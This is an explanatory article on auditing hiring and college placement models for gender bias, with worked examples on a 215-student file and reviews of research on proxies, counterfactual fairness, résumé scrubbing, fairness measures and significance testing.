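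The results support only the claim that the bias term helps prediction. Compared with a standard penalty on large weights, it raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.0% and recall, apparently averaged over the two outcomes, from 68.9% to 76.6%. The results do not include a comparison of errors between men and women or between minority and majority students. If the p-values are mostly noise, as the count suggests, the improvement may have little to do with bias.

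MAYA could still help colleges support students early, as the researchers intended. If employers reject women from one major, a college that wants to coach those women needs a forecast that reflects this. But the model uses gender, minority status and hometown as inputs, so employers should not have access to it.

### Getting a job or getting a good salary

In the 215-student file, the gap in placement between men and women is just under nine percentage points. *RAWLSNET*, which used the file to test a method for equalizing opportunity, looked at salary instead and found much larger gaps, partly because it compared students with similar school marks. The women had better marks than the men, so the overall placement rate understates their disadvantage. The table therefore gives placement both overall and for students with similar marks.

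| Outcome | Students compared | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed | All | 63.2% | 71.9% | 8.7 |
| Placed | Secondary school mark below 70% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 15.2 |
| Placed | Secondary school mark of 70% or more | 86.5% | 100% | 13.5 |
| Good salary (*RAWLSNET* estimate) | Low school score | 30.6% | 50.9% | 20.3 |
| Good salary (*RAWLSNET* estimate) | High school score | 33.9% | 61.9% | 28.0 |

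An auditor who looked only at overall placement would find no breach of the four-fifths rule. If a good salary counted as being selected, the women's rate would be 60% of the men's among low scorers and 55% among high scorers, and both would fail badly. Women with high school scores even had a lower estimated chance of a good salary than men with low ones. (Whether gaps in so small a file could be due to chance is a separate question, which needs a statistical test.)

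The salary figures are estimates from a model. *RAWLSNET* first split every mark, and salary, at its median, so that each student was simply "high" or "low" on each. This keeps the arithmetic manageable but treats a salary just above the median like one several times as large. It then fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it directly influences, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The chance of a good salary for gender $g$ and school score $s$ comes from adding up all the routes through the diagram:

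$$P(\text{good salary}\mid g,s)=\sum_x P(\text{good salary}\mid g,s,x)\,P(x\mid g,s)$$

where $x$ stands for each combination of the later marks, the employability test and work experience. The result can differ from a simple count of students, because a missing arrow in the diagram means an influence that the model assumes away.

The 67 students without a placement have no salary, and the paper doesn't explain how the salary figures account for them. If the researchers dropped them, the figures describe pay among the 148 students with jobs. If they entered the missing salaries as zero, the figures combine the chance of getting a job with the pay. The published percentages put about half the students above the median, as either method would, so we can't use them to tell which method was used. With zeros, the gap in placement would explain part of the gap in salary, though probably not most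 of it among students with high scores.

*RAWLSNET* was meant to apply the philosopher John Rawls's principle that people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects whatever their background. The file contains no measure of ambition, and the researchers used the secondary school score to stand for talent. They admit that this choice is imperfect, since a child's home and schooling affect exam results. They also consider it very plausible that talent does not depend on gender, yet the women in the file have clearly better school marks than the men. Either the marks measure something besides talent, or the women who reached this MBA were a more select group than the men. In both cases, a man and a woman with equal marks may not be equally talented, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

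*RAWLSNET* then changed one table in the network, the chance of getting a competitive internship, until gender no longer affected the chance of a good salary. That chance became 43.1% for everyone with a low school score and 47.8% for everyone with a high score. The file has no internship column, so this must be the work experience column renamed. The calculation also assumes that giving out more internships would raise pay. It demonstrates the method but is not a sound basis for a placement office to plan its internships.

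National data show the same problem with a yes-or-no label. Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, analysed India's 2025 labour force survey, which covers about 83,000 graduates in work. A model that predicts employment would count all of them as successes. But 24.6% of the Scheduled Caste graduates and 32.0% of the Scheduled Tribe graduates worked on farms or in elementary jobs such as construction labour, compared with 12.1% of graduates in the mostly upper-caste group. Software developers made up 5.3% of that group and 2.1% of the Scheduled Caste group. The survey includes graduates of all ages and from every kind of college, so the shares would differ among new MBAs. A college that has salary and job title records should still compare groups on those as well as on placement, and decide how to handle missing entries before looking at the results.

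## Finding gender and other protected attributes in the input data

Deleting the gender column stops a model from using gender directly. But if employers treated men and women with similar records differently, the placement results still reflect that difference, and a model trained on them will reproduce part of it through inputs that correlate with gender.

### How other inputs absorb the effect of gender

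Let $y$ be the label, $x$ an input and $g$ gender, with 1 for a woman. Suppose the data follow

$$y = b_0 + b\,x + c\,g + \text{error},$$

where $c$ is the difference for women with the same $x$. Gender is also related to the input:

$$g = d_0 + d\,x + \text{error}.$$

A model without the gender column has only $x$ to work with. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (b_0 + c\,d_0) + (b + c\,d)\,x + \text{error}.$$

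The coefficient on $x$ is now $b + cd$ instead of $b$. It changes only if women do better or worse than men with the same $x$ ($c \neq 0$) and $x$ is more common in one sex ($d \neq 0$).

For example, in the file of 215 business students, let $x$ be 1 for students with 70% or more in the secondary school exam and 0 for the rest. A least-squares fit on $x$ and gender gives $b = 0.444$ and $c = -0.144$, so women's chance of placement is about 14 percentage points lower than that of men in the same band. Women make up 42.5% of the high scorers and 30.5% of the rest, so $d = 0.121$. Without the gender column, the coefficient on a high mark falls to $0.444 - 0.144 \times 0.121 = 0.427$. A high mark therefore adds 1.7 points less to the predicted chance of placement, because women are more likely to have one. This reduction also applies to men with high marks, all of whom got a job.

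With several inputs, each coefficient can absorb part of the gender penalty. In a linear model, the average woman still receives a fraction $R^2$ of the penalty $c$, relative to the average man, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in gender that the other inputs explain. In this example $R^2$ is 0.015, so about 0.2 of the 14.4 points remain. If the other inputs identified gender perfectly, all 14.4 points would remain, and deleting the gender column would not reduce the penalty.

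Inputs can also produce a gap between men's and women's forecasts even if employers treat both identically. For example, the human resources track would lower women's average forecast because it is more common among the women in the data.

### Which inputs carry gender

A column can reveal more about gender at one college than at another. In the *batch profile 2020* of IIM Calcutta, a leading Indian business school, 86% of the men and 73% of the women had studied engineering, so the earlier field of study carries some information about gender. The gap was smaller in the *batch profile 2019*, at 89% and 84%, and could be due to chance because that batch had only 152 women. In the 2020 profile, 62% of both men and women had work experience, whereas among the 215 students, about 37% of the men and 29% of the women did.

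Occupation is a stronger clue to gender. *Bios* is a dataset of 257,478 short biographies covering 28 occupations. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) lists the number of men and women in each occupation. Women make up 93% of the dietitians and 16% of the software engineers. Guessing the more common gender in each occupation would be right for 63% of people, compared with 54% for guessing "man" every time.

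Some rare entries identify an applicant's sex, such as a degree from a women's college or a hobby listed as "captain of the women's cricket team". These barely change the average $R^2$ because few applicants have them, but those few can receive the whole penalty. Career gaps are much more common but less conclusive. More women than men leave work to look after children, so a model that marks down gaps will mark down more women.

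Input data can also reveal other protected attributes. The year of a first degree indicates age fairly well, and grades carry some information about caste at the elite college in Shukla's study. An input is not illegitimate just because it is related to a protected attribute. In the file of 215 students, for example, school marks are related to gender, but they also predict placement within each sex.

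### Checking the inputs

An auditor can start by comparing each input between groups, using averages for marks and percentages for categories. The auditor can also compare how often values are missing, since a missing entry can also be a proxy. This takes minutes and requires the gender column but no model.

Comparing one column at a time misses combinations of columns that together reveal gender. An auditor can look for these by training a second model to predict gender from the remaining inputs and testing it on students it has not seen. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because 139 of the 215 students in the file are men, so always guessing "man" is right 65% of the time. Guessing "woman" for everyone on the human resources track and "man" for everyone else is right only 57% of the time, even though the track does carry information about gender. A better measure is the average of two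 shares, the share of women identified correctly and the share of men identified correctly. Guessing by track scores 55.5% on this measure, compared with 50% for any guess that ignores the data.

Kumar, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Statistics and Machine Learning Techniques for Effective Decision Making*, ran such a model on the same file and report that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the gender of placed students with 88% accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right for 68% of them. The result suggests that the columns reveal much more about gender together than singly, but the estimate is rough because there are only 148 placed students.

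Yu and colleagues ran the same check on their much larger university dataset for four attributes: gender, ethnic minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and financial need. Only gender was plausibly encoded in the other inputs. Their measure of fit, which is on a different scale from the $R^2$ above, was 0.16 for online students and 0.19 for residential ones. An auditor therefore has to run the check for each attribute, since a column that reveals gender may not reveal financial need.

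If gender can be predicted well from the inputs, the placement model could be using that information. To find out whether it does, the auditor retrains the model without the suspect inputs and compares its accuracy and the gap between groups with those of the original. If the gap narrows and accuracy hardly changes, the inputs were not worth including. If accuracy falls, the college has to decide whether the inputs reflected students' ability or employers' preferences, because these measurements alone cannot distinguish the two.

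Dropping one column may also change nothing because another carries the same information. *Designing for Ethical AI* reports high variance inflation factors for all five marks in the 215-student file, which would mean that the other inputs predict each mark very well, but it also reports low correlations between the marks. High factors often arise when the calculation leaves out the intercept, so the correlations are probably the better guide to how much the marks overlap. Removing suspect inputs both one at a time and together is still safer.

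Feature attributions can miss gender's influence on a prediction because they cover only the model's inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, measures each input's average contribution to a prediction over all possible combinations of the other inputs. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, this is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. In the one-input model above, a high school mark contributes $0.427 \times (1 - 0.405) = 0.254$, or 25 points, to a student's prediction. A chart of the attributions would show no contribution from gender, although the mark's coefficient has absorbed part of its effect.

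When gender and its proxies are both in the model, SHAP splits the credit between them, so each can look harmless. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its reasoning is fair. In their proof, a vendor builds a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's test cases and unfairly on real applicants, and the auditor would get the same explanations from it as from a fair model. Attributions are therefore useful for finding suspect inputs but are poor evidence that a model is fair.

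### Counterfactual fairness

A counterfactual test changes only the explicit marker of gender in a record, such as the column entry or the name (as researchers often do with language models), and compares the outputs. A model that uses neither a gender column nor names passes automatically, because the test changes none of its inputs. Counterfactual fairness is stricter. It requires the prediction for a female student to be the same as it would have been if she had been a man and everything that gender influences had changed accordingly. As a man, student 19 might have chosen finance instead of human resources, and the forecast might then have been higher.

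Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, use the standard definition, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. Here $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ the rest of the record, and $U$ the background factors that nobody recorded, such as diligence. The arrow means "if the attribute had been". The calculation has three steps. It estimates a student's $U$ from the actual record, sets the attribute to the other value, and works out the new record and the new prediction.

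The last step requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the business students, someone would have to decide whether gender affects school marks, specialization and work experience. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. If the graph has an arrow from gender to school marks, this rule excludes the best predictor in the file. The result depends on a graph that the data cannot fully confirm. Popoola and Sheppard describe a less strict version, in which the auditor can declare some causal paths acceptable. Gender could then affect the forecast through marks, for example, but not through career gaps.

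Kim and Kim tested the idea on public education data. For three of the four tasks, they generated the graphs with an algorithm that assumes linear relationships. For the fourth, which involved law students, they used a known graph and estimated an unrecorded background factor. They then compared a model that used the attribute, a model that left it out, and a counterfactually fair model. The table gives the distance between the groups' predictions, which is how far one group's predictions would have to move, on average, to match the other's. The units differ from row to row.

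| Students and outcome | Attribute | With the attribute | Without it | Counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law students, first-year grades | Race and gender | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Open University students, course result | Disability | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils, mathematics grade | Gender | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Portuguese pupils, Portuguese grade | Gender | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

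Deleting the attribute halved the gap in the first two rows and barely changed it for mathematics. The fair models closed most of the remaining gap for the law students with little loss of accuracy, as the typical error of a linear regression rose from 0.86 to 0.90. For the Open University students, they barely improved fairness, and a random forest became clearly worse at telling passes from failures.

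In mathematics, the typical error rose from 2.0 to 4.2 points on a 20-point scale. Kim and Kim infer that the models rely heavily on information related to gender, but the error seems to have risen because the rule excluded earlier grades in the same subject, which predict the final grade well for boys and girls alike. Deleting gender alone left the error unchanged, so gender itself added nothing to the forecast. The graph had an arrow from gender to study time and another from study time to the first grade of the year, and the rule then excluded both earlier grades, study time, absences and several other inputs.

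The measure also makes such a model look fairer than it is, because the distance between groups falls to zero if every pupil gets the same prediction. The mathematics model had moved some way in that direction. A small distance therefore does not show that a pupil's forecast would have been the same with the other gender. The graphs look fragile too, because gender directly affects how often pupils go out with friends in the mathematics graph but only indirectly in the Portuguese one, although the pupils come from the same two schools. Counterfactual fairness is more useful to a placement office as a question to ask about each input than as a rule for choosing inputs.

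### Traces of gender in text

Résumés and letters are free text, so gender can't be removed from them by deleting a column. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a résumé-scoring tool. The tool had learned from the company's mostly male hiring records and marked down terms associated with women. These terms included the names of women's colleges, according to *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026).

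Real hiring records rarely show which applicants deserved the job, so researchers built FairCVdb, a dataset of 24,000 synthetic résumés for which they know the answer. Each résumé has a short biography and seven scores for things like education, experience and languages. A formula with weights from personnel experts gives each résumé a suitability score that ignores gender. The researchers made a second set of suitability scores by deliberately lowering the women's scores. A tool trained on the second set should learn to discriminate if it can detect gender in the text, and researchers can check its shortlist against the first set.

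Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, did this with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which turned the biographies into numbers for a scoring network. Gender was not among the other inputs. These are the results for BERT's shortlist of 500:

| Training | Women on the shortlist | Women per man | Share of the best 500 candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 1.06 | 78.2% |
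| Biased scores | 30.6% | 0.44 | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 49.2% | 0.97 | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 0.85 | 83.0% |

The tool found gender in the biographies and used it to reproduce the bias. It also missed more of the best candidates, which would hurt the employer as well as the women. RoBERTa's results were similar.

The researchers used an attribution method to find the 30 most influential words for each gender in each of four job sectors. These included names for family roles such as "husband", as well as "children" and "family", which were influential in women's biographies. In the education sector, the women's list included "psychology" and "health", and the men's list included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers then masked the gendered words and people's names and retrained the tool on the same biased scores.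 The resulting shortlist was almost balanced.

Adversarial training does not change the text. A second network is trained to predict gender from the tool's internal numbers, while the tool is trained to make that prediction fail. This worked less well for balance, and women and men remained partly distinguishable inside the network. However, it found more of the best candidates than even the tool trained on unbiased scores. Biased scores should not be better training data than unbiased ones, so some of the gain probably comes from how the extra task affects training.

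Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, directly measured how much information about gender remains after scrubbing. They tested nine language models on the same résumés, with the original biographies and with versions that leave out names, pronouns and titles. A classifier correctly identified gender in 97–99.5% of the original biographies and 74.5–80% of the scrubbed ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half the profiles belong to women. Predictions that are 75–80% accurate explain about a quarter to a third of the variation in gender. By the rule for linear models, roughly that share of a penalty could survive the scrubbing.

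Their shortlists of 100 are consistent with this. The table gives the ratio of women to men for tools trained on the biased scores, from the worst language model to the best.

| Biographies | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24–0.33 | 0.35–0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 0.67–0.92 | 0.64–0.89 |

Scrubbing helped far more than adversarial training, and doing both was not reliably better than scrubbing alone. After scrubbing, the most common ratio of women to men selected was 0.72, or 42 women and 58 men. Only two of the nine models reached the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, though with 100 places, one or two people can determine whether a model reaches it. A firmer finding is that all nine models still selected a smaller share of the best women than of the best men.

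Peña and colleagues probably got closer to balance because they also masked words such as "children", which scrubbing with a fixed list misses. Their longer shortlist also helps, since a penalty usually matters most at the very top. But both studies make men and women equally suitable and model bias as a simple deduction for women. Real employers may also penalize the career gap or the women's college itself, which masking pronouns does not prevent.

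### Recommendation letters

Alexander and colleagues tested whether a small language model could identify applicants' gender from 8,992 real letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced applicants' names with neutral markers and changed every male word to its female counterpart, so that "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". With only the names replaced, the model identified gender almost perfectly. After the gendered words were also changed, it was right for 63% of the letters.

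Always guessing "man" would have been more accurate, because 69% of the letters were for men, though the paper calls this result well above chance. The average of the recognition rates for women (40%) and men (74%) is more informative. It is 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, and with about 900 letters in the test, that difference is unlikely to be luck. The signal is still weak, explaining only about 2% of the variation in gender, far less than in the scrubbed biographies. One likely reason is that all these applicants wanted to enter the same profession.

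Words such as "delightful", "humanitarian" and "children" pointed towards women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" towards men. Masking the most predictive words lowered the average only slightly, to 56–57%. The larger model, Llama 2, fell to exactly 50% or just below because it began to label nearly every letter "man". The masked letters still contained information about gender, since the small model could still detect it.

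The masked words also carried information relevant to selection. "Leadership" suggested that an applicant was a man, but it is also a quality a hospital may want, and humanitarian work is an achievement. Alexander and colleagues warn that removing every cue hides applicants' strengths and experience, especially those of people from marginalized groups. They had no data on who was accepted, so they could show that gender is detectable in the letters but not whether it changed anyone's chances.

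### Reasons to keep the attribute

Auditors need to know each person's gender to compare selection rates or errors between men and women. A college that wants a gender-blind model should therefore keep gender in a separate file and join it to the predictions for the audit. If the college deletes gender from its records altogether, proxies for gender can still affect the predictions, and any resulting harm is harder to find.

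Including a protected attribute in the model can also make its probabilities more accurate for each group. Among the 215 students, women found jobs less often than men with similar school marks, so a forecast based on marks alone is too optimistic for women. If the forecast is used to decide who gets coaching, this error makes women look less in need of help than they are. But adding gender to a model that selects candidates for interviews would lower women's scores because they are women, which is disparate treatment.

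Including a protected attribute in the input data often makes little difference. When Yu and colleagues added their four protected attributes to the dropout models in 2021, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 75.8% for online students and stayed at 83.9% for residential ones. The gaps in errors between groups did not change significantly either. The attributes alone explained hardly any of the variation in dropout at this university, so adding them could do little to improve the predictions.

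The rankings did shift slightly. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with low financial need moved up the risk list by an average of 105 places, and those with high need moved down by 60. Yu and colleagues consider this a small gain in fairness, because needier students, who drop out more often, get less alarming forecasts. But the list is meant for offering support, and if advisers work from the top, the change puts students with less financial need ahead of students with more.

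Kim and Kim's newer comparison had similar accuracy results, with one exception. Removing gender hardly changed most models' errors for the Portuguese pupils, but removing race and gender raised a random forest's typical error for the law students from 0.71 to 0.77. The attribute matters more where groups' outcomes differ substantially and the other inputs do not account for the difference, so a college should train its model with and without it and compare the results for each group.

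## Choosing fairness measures and calculating them

After joining the separate gender file to a model's predictions, an auditor can compare the results for women and men. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures for this, and the same predictions can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Most audits of placement and hiring models need only four of these measures.

### Four measures and who defends them

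Let $Y$ be 1 for a person with the good outcome, such as finding a job, and $\hat{Y}$ be 1 for a person whom the model selects or expects to be placed. $A$ is the protected attribute, here gender. Each measure requires one or two rates to be the same for women and men.

| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR), the share of people with the good outcome whom the model selects | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ |
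| Equalized odds | The TPR, and also the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people without the good outcome whom the model selects | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ and $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A)$ |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who have the good outcome | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A)$ |

Demographic parity holds when women and men are selected at the same rate. It doesn't use the label, so biased records of past hiring can't distort it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper about predicting reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for hiring groups in equal proportions.

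Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. The first is that an employer could choose the best men, pick women at random and still pass, provided the percentages match. The second is that a perfectly accurate model fails whenever the groups' outcomes differ. In the file of 215 business students, such a model would select 71.9% of the men and 63.2% of the women. The second objection assumes that the label is a fair measure of ability. If employers turned down capable women, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly ought to fail. The first objection holds however good the label is.

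A model satisfies equal opportunity if it finds the same share of the good candidates in each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this measure together with equalized odds. A perfectly accurate model always passes both, so a developer can make a model fairer by improving its predictions. They also argue that the measures shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can reduce it. Equal opportunity doesn't take unsuitable candidates into account, so a tool could pass while letting through many unsuitable men and few unsuitable women. Equalized odds would catch that, but neither measure can detect bias in the label itself.

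A tool satisfies predictive parity if its "yes" is equally reliable for women and men. The equivalent for scores is calibration, which means that among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the good outcome. Chouldechova notes that calibration is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, the field that many employment tests come from. Without calibration, the same score could mean a lower chance of success for women, which would give whoever uses the scores an incentive to treat women with that score worse, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. But a tool can satisfy predictive parity and still miss most of the capable women, as long as it is right about the few it selects.

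### Matching the measure to the use

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list 13 criteria for choosing a fairness measure. The two that matter most for placement and hiring are whether the label is reliable and whether it is worse to miss a good candidate or to select a bad one. They count hiring among the areas where labels are often unreliable, because the label is a human decision. Their approach favours demographic parity when the label is unreliable, and equal opportunity or equalized odds when it is reliable and the main concern is missing good candidates.

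Forecasts that decide who gets help differ from hiring decisions. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) point out that every job applicant wants a "yes", whereas a student wants a warning only if they are at risk. Dunkelau and Duong recommend equalized odds because a correct forecast is the best result for every student. Their argument assumes that recorded differences between groups are real. They defend this assumption even where grading was biased, since biased grades still lower a student's final result.

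The assumption is reasonable when choosing whom to coach, because a woman whom employers reject unfairly still needs help, but not when choosing whom to interview, because the record of those rejections would count against her.

| Use of the model | Measure to put first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offering coaching | Equal false positive rates for the forecast "placed" | These are the students who need coaching and miss it |
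| Interview list, with a label the college trusts | Equal opportunity | Capable students lose interviews when the model misses them |
| Interview list, with a label that probably reflects employers' bias | Demographic parity | It doesn't depend on the label |
| Scores that recruiters read | Calibration | The same score should mean the same chance for everyone |

The college should choose its main measure before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that the model passes. It should still publish the results for the other measures. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies that use a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

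### The four measures for 215 students

The lookup table from the start of the worked example predicts "placed" for everyone who scored at least 60% in the secondary school exam. Its results are below. The last column gives the approximate probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal.

| Rate | Women | Men | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
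| Selection rate | 60 of 76 (78.9%) | 105 of 139 (75.5%) | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| True positive rate | 47 of 48 (97.9%) | 91 of 100 (91.0%) | 6.9 | 0.12 |
| False positive rate | 13 of 28 (46.4%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| Positive predictive value | 47 of 60 (78.3%) | 91 of 105 (86.7%) | 8.3 | 0.16 |

Women again do slightly better than men if the forecasts are used to choose who gets an interview, and worse if they are used to choose who gets coaching. Predictive parity also fails, since a forecast of "placed" is wrong for 22% of the women and 13% of the men who receive one. But every gap in the table could easily be due to chance.

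The verdict also depends on the cut-off. At 70% in the school exam, the true positive rate falls to 67% for women and 50% for men, so the gap more than doubles. Where users can move the cut-off, calibration is more informative because it covers the whole range of scores. The lookup table's scores are too high for women in every band:

| Secondary school mark | Score for everyone | Women with jobs | Men with jobs |
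|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20% | 1 of 16 (6%) | 9 of 34 (26%) |
| 60% to just under 70% | 72% | 15 of 23 (65%) | 41 of 55 (75%) |
| 70% or more | 94% | 32 of 37 (86%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

### Testing whether a gap could be chance

The impact ratio for the students' actual placements is $0.632/0.719 = 0.88$, which is above the four-fifths threshold. To find out how much weight this can bear, the auditor needs a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply the usual one to 4.2 million applications that the vendor Pymetrics had scored. They count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the test statistic $z$ is at least 1.96:

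$$z = \frac{s_m - s_w}{\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}}$$

Here $s_m$ and $s_w$ are the men's and women's rates, $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of men and women, and $\hat{s}$ is the rate for everyone together. In the file, 148 of 215 students found jobs, so $\hat{s} = 0.688$ and

$$z = \frac{0.719-0.632}{\sqrt{0.688 \times 0.312 \times \left(\frac{1}{139}+\frac{1}{76}\right)}} = 1.33.$$

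The p-value is about 0.18, meaning that if women and men had the same chance of a job, a gap at least this large would appear in about 18% of samples of this size.

A confidence interval is more useful than the test because it gives the range of ratios that fit the data. Its limits come from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s_w}{n_w s_w}+\frac{1-s_m}{n_m s_m}} = 0.102.$$

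The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.72 to 1.07. At the low end, the ratio would be well below the four-fifths threshold, and at the high end, women would be placed at a slightly higher rate than men. The overall placement rates are therefore not enough to establish either fairness or bias.

How many students would settle it? To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, each group needs about

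$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[s_w(1-s_w)+s_m(1-s_m)]}{(s_m-s_w)^2} \approx 440$$

students. With 76 women and 139 men, the test would miss such a gap about three times in four.

Testing a model makes the shortage worse, because developers usually hold back about 20% of the data for the test. Here that leaves 43 students, about 15 of them women. Changing the prediction for one woman moves the women's selection rate by about 7 percentage points. Only about ten of those women will have found jobs, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the women's true positive rate by about 10 points. Even if a model had the same 70% chance of selecting each student in that test set, the four-fifths rule would flag adverse impact against one sex or the other about 27% of the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for hiring agents built on language models, also notes that the rule "fires readily"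 in small samples because it ignores sampling error. A college can include all 76 women in the test by using cross-validation, which splits the students into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four.

Comparing women only with men who had similar school marks gives a clearer result. The lookup table's probabilities for the 76 women add up to 54.6 jobs, but the women got 48. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the comparisons from the three bands, gives $z = 2.63$ and a p-value of about 0.01. Comparing only students in the same band and the same MBA specialization lowers the expected number of jobs to 53.8, with a p-value of about 0.02.

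Women in this file probably did worse than men with similar marks, by more than chance would explain. This doesn't prove that employers discriminated. More of the men had work experience, which probably explains a little more of the gap, and the file doesn't record who was looking for a job. School marks were also an obvious comparison only because earlier results had pointed to them, and an auditor who tries many comparisons will eventually find one with a low p-value.

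If an employer tests a tool separately for 100 jobs at the 5% level, the tests will flag about five of them even if the tool treats everyone alike. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also report results with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no higher than $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its place in the order, and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. For Hispanic applicants, the correction cut the share of positions counted as having adverse impact from 6.1% to 0.8%.

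In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. With 20,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.98. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because its samples run into the thousands. An audit should report both the impact ratio and the significance test result, along with the number of people in each group.

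### Limits of the four-fifths rule

The result of the four-fifths rule depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the ratio of rejection rates generally differs from the ratio of selection rates. In the file, 28.1% of men and 36.8% of women had no job. The men's rate is 76% of the women's, below the 80% threshold, so a gap that passes the rule when measured by placement rates would fail it when measured by non-placement rates.

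The choice of fairness measure matters most when a tool selects nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Selection rates of 95% for men and 77% for women pass the four-fifths rule, even though women are more than four times as likely to be rejected. Rates of 2% and 1.5% differ by only half a percentage point but fail the rule.

Watkins and colleagues also criticize software that calculates the ratio incorrectly. The US guideline divides by the highest group's rate, but a common formula in fairness research always divides by the majority group's rate. With the lookup table's cut-off at 70%, the guideline's method shows adverse impact against men. The other formula divides by the men's rate because men are the majority, which gives a ratio of 1.35 and no warning.

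The 0.8 rule is most useful as a quick check for where an auditor should look further. It is not the legal boundary between fair and unfair, since the guideline makes an exception for differences based on small numbers and courts give significance tests more weight. An employer's ratio can also meet the 0.8 threshold across all applicants but fall below it for individual jobs.

### Why the measures conflict

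When the groups' base rates differ, a model usually cannot pass every fairness measure. The conflict is arithmetic, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

Let $p$ be a group's base rate and $n$ its size. The model correctly selects $\text{TPR} \times p \times n$ people. For every correct selection, it makes $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the $(1-p)\,n$ people without the good outcome gives the false positive rate:

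$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Suppose a placement model has a PPV of 0.85 and a TPR of 0.90 for both sexes, so it satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity. Among the 215 students, the base rate is 0.719 for men and 0.632 for women, and the formula gives

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{men}} = \frac{0.719}{0.281}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 0.90 = 0.41, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{women}} = \frac{0.632}{0.368}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 0.90 = 0.27.$$

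The model therefore fails equalized odds. If the college used it to offer coaching, 41% of the men who needed coaching would miss it, compared with 27% of the women. The developer could equalize the false positive rates, but then the PPV or the TPR would have to differ.

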